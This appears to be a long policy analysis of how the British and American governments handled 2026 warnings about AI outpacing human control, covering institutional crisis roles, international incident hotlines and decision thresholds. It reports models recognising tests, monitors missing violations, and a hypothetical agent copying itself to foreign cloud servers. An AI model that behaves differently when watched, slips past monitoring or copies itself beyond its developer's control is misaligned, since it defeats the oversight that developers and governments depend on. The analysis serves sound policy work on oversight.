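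In a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November, the AI Security Institute's two directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about recursive self-improvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In this process, an AI system designs a more capable successor, that successor designs another, and people contribute little or nothing. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham published the letter on 30 November.

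The danger starts well before full automation. As the business publication Inc. Russia summarizes the reasoning, once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to check the work. Any fault those systems miss can affect how the company builds its next model.

The institute combined its own tests with figures from developers and independent researchers. Several of the figures appear in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary, and in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

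| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI, under human supervision | Under 1% in February | 26% in August | Anthropic |
| AI work directed by each OpenAI researcher in a day | About half an eight-hour day at the start of 2026 | Almost six eight-hour days | OpenAI |
| Time for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone to double | Eight months | Under five months by February, and shorter since | The institute |
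| Pace at which models improve | | About twice as fast as before | METR, from internal company data |
| Test runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested | | 85%, despite efforts to disguise the tests | The institute |

The two developers' figures mostly measure activity. Six days of agent work is not equivalent to six days of useful research, and agents at OpenAI still needed human help with more than half of their longer tasks. Inc. Russia adds that at public prices the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. That is evidence of heavy use, but not much evidence of what OpenAI got from it. Anthropic had also recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

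The evidence about the monitoring of AI systems is more worrying. Around 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of their work, and people look at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. One guess is that the reasoning contained plausible excuses for the behaviour.

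These error rates make test results less reassuring to the governments that depend on them, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. They don't show that a dangerous model has escaped or soon will. The institute concluded that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, which doesn't show that the techniques will fail.

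Burnham read out the directors' main conclusion. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said progress might speed up sharply as early as 2027, or it might slow because developers run short of computing power or new training data, or because AI systems cannot interpret ambiguous results by themselves. They also acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' own assessments.

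This is far better than a bare warning, because a sceptical official could check each of those limits over the following year. But "highly uncertain" is as vague as "serious possibility", the phrase American analysts used in 1951, and two ministers could take it to mean very different odds.

### What Burnham did with it

Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and planned to call Altman. He asked both men what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were, and what governments should do. The letter therefore looks like a written version of advice he was already receiving, in a form that Parliament could read, and is unlikely to have been what first persuaded him.

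On Monday 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He added that it was not "all doom". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
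- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. In the meantime, the institute was to publish draft standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

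The standards would be voluntary, and Burnham asked developers to be transparent but did not propose requiring it. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

By then some harm was visible. In the last full week of November, a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and state pensions. Burnham said investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences, and an amendment committing the government to consider whether the cyber bill should cover its own services. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

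The attack made AI harder to ignore, but it was poor evidence for the institute's main claim. Nothing Burnham said about it suggested that an AI system had escaped its developer or improved itself. The use of AI to attack a pensions system is a serious but more familiar kind of problem. Better cyber defences may help a great deal with such attacks, but they would help much less if a developer could no longer check its own models.

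### The case for doubting the warnings

Trump objects that if the United States slows down, China will take its place. The employees partly agree in their letter, saying that each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask for an international effort. That answers the objection to the United States slowing down alone. But an international slowdown depends on China agreeing to it and on others being able to verify that China complies. Nobody has the tools to verify this yet, which is why the employees ask for them.

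Anthropic's financial interests are another reason to doubt the warnings. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, says the company was preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. According to Reuters, Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning may also serve as advertising, and lawyers list many risks in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

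Anthropic also has a financial reason not to encourage a slowdown. It has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so a slowdown would leave it paying for machines it could not fully use. Coxon's warning is even harder to explain as marketing, because he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The simplest way to avoid the question of motive is to give the institute's own test results more weight than the companies' accounts of their productivity.

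Computer scientists also disagree. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign their October letter. He thinks the recent incidents are mainly evidence of engineering errors, not of a threat to human existence. The letter's supporters also blame weak testing and containment, so the two sides partly agree on what went wrong, but they disagree about the remedy. If the errors are ordinary, companies may correct them as they gain experience. Hinton and Bengio reply that voluntary commitments have not been enough to make companies do so.

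In the spring, the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, The Record reported. He said people had issued similar warnings about earlier AI tools, but he still thought organisations should reassess their defences because hacking tools were steadily becoming easier to get.

A minister learns little by comparing the published probabilities, because they are personal judgements about different outcomes. Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade, while Amodei has given 25% for things going "really, really badly". Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that with exponential progress governments can respond only too early or too late. He is right that perfect timing is unlikely, but the harm from acting too early or too late depends on the measure. Testing more models a year too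 soon wastes some money, though far less than halting development a year too soon could cost.

### What moved each government

Dates can rule out some explanations. A break-in in July cannot have caused a plan that was in the newspapers in May. But several possible causes reached London in the same week at the end of November, and their dates are too close together to separate their effects.

The incidents explain some of Washington's steps much better than others. Mythos seems to have done more to prompt the plan to vet models and Trump's summer order. Almost eight weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Sanger and Volz still found almost no substantive response. The accord came six days after Australia announced the Medicare breach, which suggests a link, but six companies and the White House probably needed longer than that to negotiate it. The clearest link came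 in October. One day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the task force demanded that companies report incidents.

In London, the October measures explicitly addressed AI agents, and Narayan cited the Australian breach. Burnham tied his review of government cyber defences to the attack on the pensions department, but that attack does not explain why he spoke at such length about AI systems building their successors.

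The arguments alone seem to have had little effect. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued against uncontrollable AI a year before Burnham's statement, and criticised the government for not producing the law it had promised. In the same month, the institute said that safeguards appeared to be improving and that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By November 2026 the institute had far more troubling evidence, and the prime minister acted on it.

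That is the best sign that evidence mattered in London, because the same source had changed its message. But it is only one comparison, and between the two assessments Britain also got a new prime minister and several AI break-ins became public. There is even less sign of persuasion in Washington, where Trump's reason for pressing ahead before the accord was the one his administration had given for a year.

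Burnham and Trump also heard the warnings from different people. Burnham could ask officials whose job is to test models and who have no financial stake in AI companies, although he also called the developers. CAISI, the officials' American counterpart, was small and had no permanent leader, and Trump's announcements followed a meeting with company heads. This difference fits the results fairly well, since the accord contains only what six companies were willing to sign. But it is equally possible that Trump preferred voluntary measures from the start and chose whom to meet accordingly.

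Domestic politics gave both Burnham and Trump reasons to act. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that keeping the promise would be popular as well as right. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office. But he chose an international compact over the promised law, which suggests that pressure from his party was not the main cause. A compact also suits a prime minister about to host the G20. In the United States, the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. It allowed Trump to show he was doing something about AI without imposing rules on an industry he wanted to protect.

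Both governments learned of the employees' letter, Hubinger's estimate and the break-ins at about the same time but responded differently, so the public warnings cannot fully explain their responses. Their leaders, institutions and elections also differed, so it is impossible to identify a single cause from the published record. Private records might reveal more. If they show that civil servants were already drafting Burnham's guardrails before the attack on the pensions department, then the attack affected the timing of his statement more than its content.

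## Who takes charge at home and between governments

A leader who accepts a warning has to pass it to someone who can act on it. By December 2026 the American and British governments had both created new bodies for AI, so officials had more places to report concerns than in the summer, but most of these bodies can only advise. The people who could respond mostly work in older departments and agencies, and they would take their hardest questions to the president or prime minister.

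### Four jobs in a crisis

A technical adviser works out what is happening and how sure anyone can be. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this for AI. Its American counterpart is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Either can tell an official that an AI agent is probably still running, but neither can order a cloud company to cut it off.

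The lead agency runs the response. Its staff gather the facts, hand out tasks and usually speak for the government. It has its own legal powers but cannot give orders to other departments.

A security council deals with questions that no single department can settle. Congress set up the US National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president. The NSC commands no agencies. Its members try to agree on a common position, and if they can't, they give the president a choice.

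In the United States, only the president can declare a national emergency, order an attack on another country, or overrule one cabinet secretary in favour of another. British law spreads formal power more widely. Most legal powers belong to the secretary of state responsible for the subject, and several senior ministers can make emergency regulations if there is no time for the monarch to make them. The decisions reserved for the prime minister are mostly about government itself, such as which minister leads when two departments both claim a crisis or neither wants it.

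### A Friday night call in Washington

Suppose a developer reports on a Friday evening that an AI agent it was testing may have copied itself to cloud servers in the United States and one other country. Nobody has lost any data, and the developer's engineers disagree about how to interpret the logs.

The call goes first to a watch centre, an office that takes reports at all hours. The FBI and CISA each have one. The duty officer alerts the other agencies and the White House Situation Room. CISA tried to improve this step in November by giving its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

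Under the draft national plan for cyber incidents, as Matthews describes it, the FBI investigates and counters the threat, CISA gives technical help to the affected organisations, and intelligence officials gather and analyse information. This works for hacking because there is a culprit to pursue and a victim to help. The Friday report involves neither so far, so the FBI could reasonably say that it has no crime to investigate, and CISA could say that nobody needs its help. The most urgent task, finding and stopping every copy of the agent, fits best under the FBI's duty to counter the threat, but an official would have to make that argument at the time.

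The agencies would coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team for a single major incident. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the National Security Council's committees can order agencies to form one, or two agencies can request it. The group does not change any agency's authority.

Agencies have formed such a group before any damage was visible. In December 2020 the company SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had hidden code in its widely used software. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed a group within days, although the attackers had been spying and nothing had stopped working. Investigators had confirmed that intrusion by then, whereas nobody has confirmed anything on the Friday of the call. The report would therefore score white on the American severity scale, and anyone asking for a group would have to argue that serious harm was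 likely.

While the agencies work, NSC staff can bring officials together the same night. Questions they cannot settle go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials, which recommends action to the president. If the FBI and CISA want a cloud company to suspend some accounts and the company agrees, the president only needs to be told afterwards. If the company refuses, or the other servers are in China, the question may go to the president that night.

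These arrangements were changing at the end of 2026. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that officials planned to reorganise cyber work through the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, a parallel council for domestic threats.

The change followed two weeks of technology failures in November, when a Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, and faults at banks and the National Security Agency led many people to suspect a hidden attack. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, describes a congressional hearing on 18 November at which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia answered for the government. Raia said the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no sign of malicious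 activity. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) also lists Secretary of State Marco Rubio as giving that answer.

Four officials gave the same message, which many governments fail to achieve. But this was an easy case because there was no attacker to stop. If the FBI had found one, somebody would have had to choose between restoring services quickly and preserving evidence, and the officials' organisations would have disagreed about which to put first.

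### The same call in London

In Britain the developer would probably call the AI Security Institute, which may already have tested the model, or the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that handles serious cyberattacks. The science department, which the institute belongs to, is the natural lead, but it does not run hospitals or power stations. If the agent reached one of those, the health or energy department would have a strong claim to at least an equal share of the lead.

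The Cabinet Office would coordinate until that was settled, and it can convene COBR, which has no fixed membership. The ministers and officials needed for the crisis look at one agreed summary of the facts and decide who will do what. Their departments then carry out those decisions under their own powers. Ministers can call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies for scientific advice. It usually meets under the government's chief scientific adviser and tries to give them a single view of the evidence. The AI Security Institute could supply much of that view, though ministers would need its first estimate before an outside panel had time to meet.

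On 30 November Burnham added a different kind of committee, the AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. Cabinet committee decisions bind the whole government, so having the prime minister as chair gives this one considerable authority. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, which requires months of policy work. The announcement did not mention COBR.

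The simplest way to divide the work is by time. COBR would decide the immediate response, such as whether to disconnect a public service, and the committee would decide whether to change Britain's rules for developers as a result. Otherwise, the same ministers could discuss the same agent in two meetings with two sets of papers. Britain also has a prime minister's AI Taskforce, which belongs with the advisers unless ministers give it a duty officer and a place in this chain.

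| Stage | United States | Britain | Where ownership is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | FBI, CISA or several other agencies | AI Security Institute or National Cyber Security Centre | Which of them the developer should ring |
| Technical judgement | CAISSI and intelligence agencies | AI Security Institute and cyber centre | Whose view prevails if they disagree |
| Running the response | FBI and CISA, through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Lead department, probably science | Who leads when there is no human attacker |
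| Settling disputes | Deputies Committee, then Principals Committee | COBR | How the new AI bodies fit in |
| Final decision | President | Prime minister, with the ministers who hold the legal powers | Who contacts the country where the other servers are |

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has released little about the Super Intelligence Force. When Trump announced it on 4 October, he did not say what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no basis in statute. The details come from copies of its charter that reached the Wall Street Journal and Politico.

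Clayton chairs the group. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. NDTV Profit's *Trump Names US Intelligence Chief Clayton As AI Czar* lists the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the members. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

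The group has to report to Trump and Wiles within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The group will look at sectors from banking and energy to farming and emergency services, and at whether the law should require companies to tell the government about breaches. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, relaying Deutsche Welle, adds that the group may consider automated alerts.

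The charter limits the group's emergency proposals to ways of strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, and industry will remain the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The White House can extend the group's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency, so any emergency plan that depends on the group may need rewriting in February 2027.

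At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the group divided some of the work. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the companies' September accord, while Michael got the reporting system. In November Trump removed Cairncross, and Clayton began standing in as cyber director too. Unless someone else has replaced Cairncross in the working group, Clayton now leads it alone.

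The group also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to loss of control. Sacks co-chairs the council and takes part in the group that requested the report. He has already dismissed one engineer's public warning, so officials relying on the section about control should find out who wrote it and which outside experts checked it.

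A group without powers of its own can still have influence, because its members have powers in their own departments. Michael told the technology news site The Information that he would use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that did not cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The Commerce Department administers most export controls, so he would need its help, but a company's lawyers would still take the threat seriously. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Kupor as saying the government is not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards and that officials keep the ability to check compliance.

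Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November Michael promised the group would publish all the laws that already apply to AI companies "in the next week or two". He meant the list to build public confidence, but a duty officer at CISA could also use it to find out whom to ask for an order.

### The Justice Department's task force and the scientists

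The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review summarises its six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- stop different offices' investigations from getting in each other's way
- recommend enforcement priorities
- deal with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies
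- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advise on new laws

The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead the group, which includes representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It can coordinate investigations, so it is more than an advisory body. But the memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies who break the law. When an agent does something nobody told it to do, there may be no lawbreaker, or only someone who broke the law through carelessness.

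The task force may also slow the agents who do respond. At its request, prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review points out that notifying the task force is not the same as seeking its approval, but still tends to delay investigations. A delay is tolerable in a fraud case, but in the Friday night example the FBI should be able to start work that night and notify the task force on Monday.

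CAISSI has the opposite problem, because its scientists have knowledge but no powers. The Associated Press reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the White House might soften inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs, since its British counterpart has about eight times its budget. Both could be right. A leader can hear a scientist's warning sooner if it comes directly, but Congress and the public would have no published record to compare it with.

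| Body | Use in a suspected emergency | Could it run the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice, and access to the president | No, though its members could use their departments' powers |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinating investigations and prosecutions | Only the law-enforcement part |
| CAISSI and the AI Security Institute | Testing models and interpreting evidence | No |
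| NSC committees | Settling disputes and preparing decisions | No, they rely on departments |
| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | Joining up agencies' work | Yes, through the agencies in it |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Policy that binds ministers | It could give directions, but its stated purpose is policy |
| COBR | Urgent decisions across departments | Yes, through departments |

### One commander or a lead agency

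When it is unclear who is responsible, politicians often demand that one person take charge. The alternative is to let an agency lead and have the White House or Downing Street step in only if needed.

An agency usually starts faster because it has staff on duty overnight, a legal mandate, and contacts at the companies involved. The Gold Eagle initiative, which the White House (2026) launched in the summer, is a good example for an ordinary danger. The Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA worked with companies to build a system for receiving reports of software flaws and fixing them quickly, using powers and money they already had. The people who run it know what a flaw is and who can repair it. Nobody has a comparable arrangement for an escaped agent, which no software company can fix by releasing a patch.

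A problem that no agency is clearly responsible for can be passed around for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* says that when White House or NSC leaders recognise a new technological risk in biology, they cannot find one agency with the authority to drive solutions across the government. Naming a commander in the White House would at least make someone responsible for such a problem, though the commander would still have to rely on staff who work for someone else.

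The White House is quicker at making decisions that agencies are bound to dispute, and it can silence competing advice. On 30 March 1979, two days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters misunderstood a radiation reading and advised the state to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. The commission's chairman then told the governor that no evacuation was necessary. President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the commission, to the plant as his personal representative, so the governor had one expert to ask. Carter used his authority to choose someone from the lead agency, and he left the engineers to manage the reactor.

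A central commander can also easily become a bottleneck. Suppose the commander's office can settle three questions an hour and the agencies send it five. After six hours, 12 questions are waiting, which will take four hours to settle, and an agent that can rent new servers has had all that time to rent them. Clayton already runs the intelligence community, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, advises the president on AI and is filling in as cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. He would bring together a lot of information as commander, but he could not do all of these jobs at the same time.

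Accountability is harder to compare. A single commander makes it clear whom to blame, but Congress votes on an agency's budget and inspectors can examine its records, while a temporary White House group gets much less of either kind of oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Several influential Republican senators did not hear about the plans before the announcement, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News.

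On balance, a lead agency is the better choice for the first hours, but it should refer three questions upward: which agency leads if two disagree, whether to cut off a service the public depends on, and whether to contact a foreign government. The people doing the work should decide everything else. In the United States, CISA is a reasonable candidate, since it has a watch centre and plans to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. The FBI would be better at pursuing the agent. Choosing one of them in advance matters more than choosing the better one, provided the other has rehearsed taking over.

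### Calling the other capital

In the Friday example, some of the servers are abroad. If they are in Canada, an American official probably has a colleague there to call. If they are in China, the problem is more delicate, because an American company's agent inside Chinese computers may look like an attack by the American government.

The United States and China have agreed in principle to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The United States announced the plans on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Their next exchange was due by November.

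NDTV Profit reported soon afterwards that Trump did not intend to cooperate with Xi on international AI governance. The channel could still survive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after they nearly went to war in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### What the hotline needed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, because leaders can study a written message with their translators and advisers before they answer. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

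Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its own leader. Operators in both capitals staffed the terminals around the clock and sent hourly test messages, including passages from literature. The agreement reserved the link for emergencies but did not otherwise prescribe when leaders should write or what they should say.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. A Soviet radar operator could have seen the aircraft without knowing why they were there. An early message about a runaway agent would similarly let Beijing know that the intrusion was not an American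 operation, and would give Chinese technicians something they could check.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The inclusion of unexplained incidents is the important part for AI, because it means governments have to send a message before anyone has finished investigating.

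### What the nuclear convention added

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation on the 28th, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention is more useful than the hotline as a model for routine work. A country must give notice when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety on the other side. It notifies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed or established cause, how it is likely to develop, and the measures taken or planned outside the site. The country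 must also send updates. Every country names a contact point that answers at all hours, and the IAEA runs exercises ranging from communications checks to full rehearsals every few years.

These arrangements depend on governments' willingness to use them. In autumn 2017, stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The convention contains no penalty for failing to report one.

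| | Moscow–Washington hotline | Nuclear notification convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Terminals with staff at all hours | A contact point in each country and at the IAEA | None made public |
| Agreed content | None | Time, place, cause, likely course and protective measures | None made public |
| Trigger | Emergencies, with unexplained nuclear incidents added in 1971 | A release that may affect safety across a border | AI incidents, without a published definition |
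| Routine tests | Hourly | Regular exercises | None made public |

The public evidence shows only which two governments the AI channel connects, what it covers and part of what would trigger its use. Officials may have settled the rest in private. If they have not, the lack of a shared definition of an incident will cause problems early. The American definition includes incidents in which nothing breaks, while China's guidelines rank incidents by severity. Washington might therefore send an urgent message about an event that Beijing considers too minor to answer.

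A first notice could be short. The sender would need to say which systems the agent had reached and when, whether it was still running, what the suspected cause was, whether any government had directed the agent, and whom the other side's technicians could call. The sender would not have to explain how the model works, which neither government would want to reveal to the other.

A working telephone line between governments does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, even though the two armed forces had a telephone link. Regular tests between technical staff might help, because the staff would get used to answering each other about matters that embarrass neither side.

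In the nuclear examples, Soviet and American forces controlled their own missiles, so each government could expect to learn of an accident from its own people. With AI, the developer usually knows first, and OpenAI sent its late email about Medicare to an Australian agency without going through Washington. If a company is equally slow to tell its own government, a direct line to Beijing will save very little time.

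### The Security Council and the G20

On 23 September, two days before the US–China announcement, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The council can meet at short notice and its resolutions can bind every member state, so it is a good place for a government to explain an incident or accuse another of hiding one. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto a resolution. The council also has no laboratory or inspectors for AI. It could ask the IAEA what had happened in a nuclear accident, but if an AI agent escaped, it would have to rely on the governments involved, which would in turn have to rely on a company for information.

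Burnham hopes instead to make some progress through the G20 with his proposed Manchester Compact. The group includes the United States, China and several countries that could be affected by an incident. His guardrails call for developers to report incidents quickly but do not require governments to warn each other. The Prime Minister's Office has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which would help governments without their own specialists interpret a warning.

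The G20 has no permanent staff to run a warning system, and its presidency changes every year, so the compact would need to be based elsewhere. Until that is arranged, members could start by exchanging the names of duty officers and sending them a test message once a month. They could do this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

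## Deciding on weak evidence

Suppose the Friday night call has reached the right officials on both sides of the Atlantic. They know that the developer's engineers see about a one in 50 chance that an agent is both loose and dangerous. They can act at once, wait for better evidence or do nothing. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for comparing these options.

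### A threshold for acting

The rule needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the threat is real.
- L is the loss it would cause if nobody acted.
- e is the share of that loss that action would prevent.
- C is the cost of acting, which the government pays whether or not the threat is real.

If officials never act, they can expect to lose pL, the probability multiplied by the loss. If they act, they pay C for certain and can still expect to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the action fails to prevent. Acting is the better choice when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

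p > C/(eL)

Suppose an action costs $0.5 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. The threshold for acting is a probability of 0.5/(0.5 × 100), or 1%. If the chance of the loss is one in 50, officials should act, although 49 times out of 50 they will have spent half a billion dollars on a false alarm. A minister who follows this rule will therefore usually appear to have wasted money, and voters seldom reward preparations they cannot see.

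### When a day's delay pays

Officials can usually spend a day checking an alarm, then act if the check hasn't cleared it. Let d be the probability that a day of checking clears a false alarm, and assume for now that checking never clears a real threat. The delay makes the action less effective, so e falls from e0 to e1.

Waiting saves money if the threat is not real and the check reveals this in time. The expected saving is (1 − p)dC. If the threat is real, waiting adds L(e0 − e1) to the damage. Waiting is better than acting now when:

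(1 − p)dC > pL(e0 − e1)

With p at 2% and d at 0.8, the left side is 0.98 × 0.8 × $0.5 billion, or $0.392 billion. If a day's delay cuts e from 0.5 to 0.4, the right side is $0.2 billion and the officials should wait. If the delay cuts e to 0.2, the right side is $0.6 billion and they should act now. The total expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | $2.00 billion |
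| Act now | $1.50 billion |
| Check for a day, with e falling to 0.4 | $1.31 billion |
| Check for a day, with e falling to 0.2 | $1.71 billion |

With the same figures, checking can be worthwhile even when the probability is far too low to justify acting immediately. If e falls only to 0.4 and the check itself is free, checking first is the best choice for any probability between about 0.25% and 3.8%. If e falls to 0.2, the range shrinks to about 0.5% to 1.3%.

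Officials may learn more by asking how fast their options are getting worse than by arguing about whether the chance of harm is 2% or 3%. For example, engineers may well know how quickly an AI agent can rent another server even if they don't know whether it is dangerous.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The first difficulty is that advisers may disagree about p by a factor of a hundred. The rule cannot settle such disagreements, but it can show which ones affect the decision. If delay is expensive, as in the last row of the table, an adviser who says 3% and one who says 10% are both recommending immediate action, so they don't need to agree on the number. If one says 0.1% and the other 10%, their recommendations differ, and the minister has to find out why their estimates are so far apart.

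If L includes an irreversible loss such as human extinction, any dollar figure large enough to seem adequate pushes the threshold close to zero. With L at $1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance would justify the $0.5 billion action, and governments receive many warnings for which nobody can rule out such odds. So officials need a minimum standard of evidence as well, such as requiring a claim that an outsider can check. Irreversibility is also a reason to prefer actions that officials can undo, because they can restore a suspended account next week but may never recover an escaped agent.

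C has to include any harm the action itself does. While a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading, *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009) described the trade-off in early measures such as closing schools. These measures do comparatively small but nearly certain harm, while the harm they might prevent is uncertain. The two kinds of harm may also fall on different people. A false alarm may also make people slower to cooperate next time, and that harm is hard to quantify.

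Checks can also miss real threats, especially if an AI model detects that it is being tested. In the example where delay cuts e to 0.4, waiting is better than acting by $0.192 billion. If the check wrongly clears one real threat in four, the expected extra damage is about $0.198 billion, slightly more than the advantage of waiting.

### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In 1976 the US government faced almost exactly this choice over swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed its decisions in *The Swine Flu Affair* at the request of Joseph Califano, who had since become secretary of health, education and welfare.

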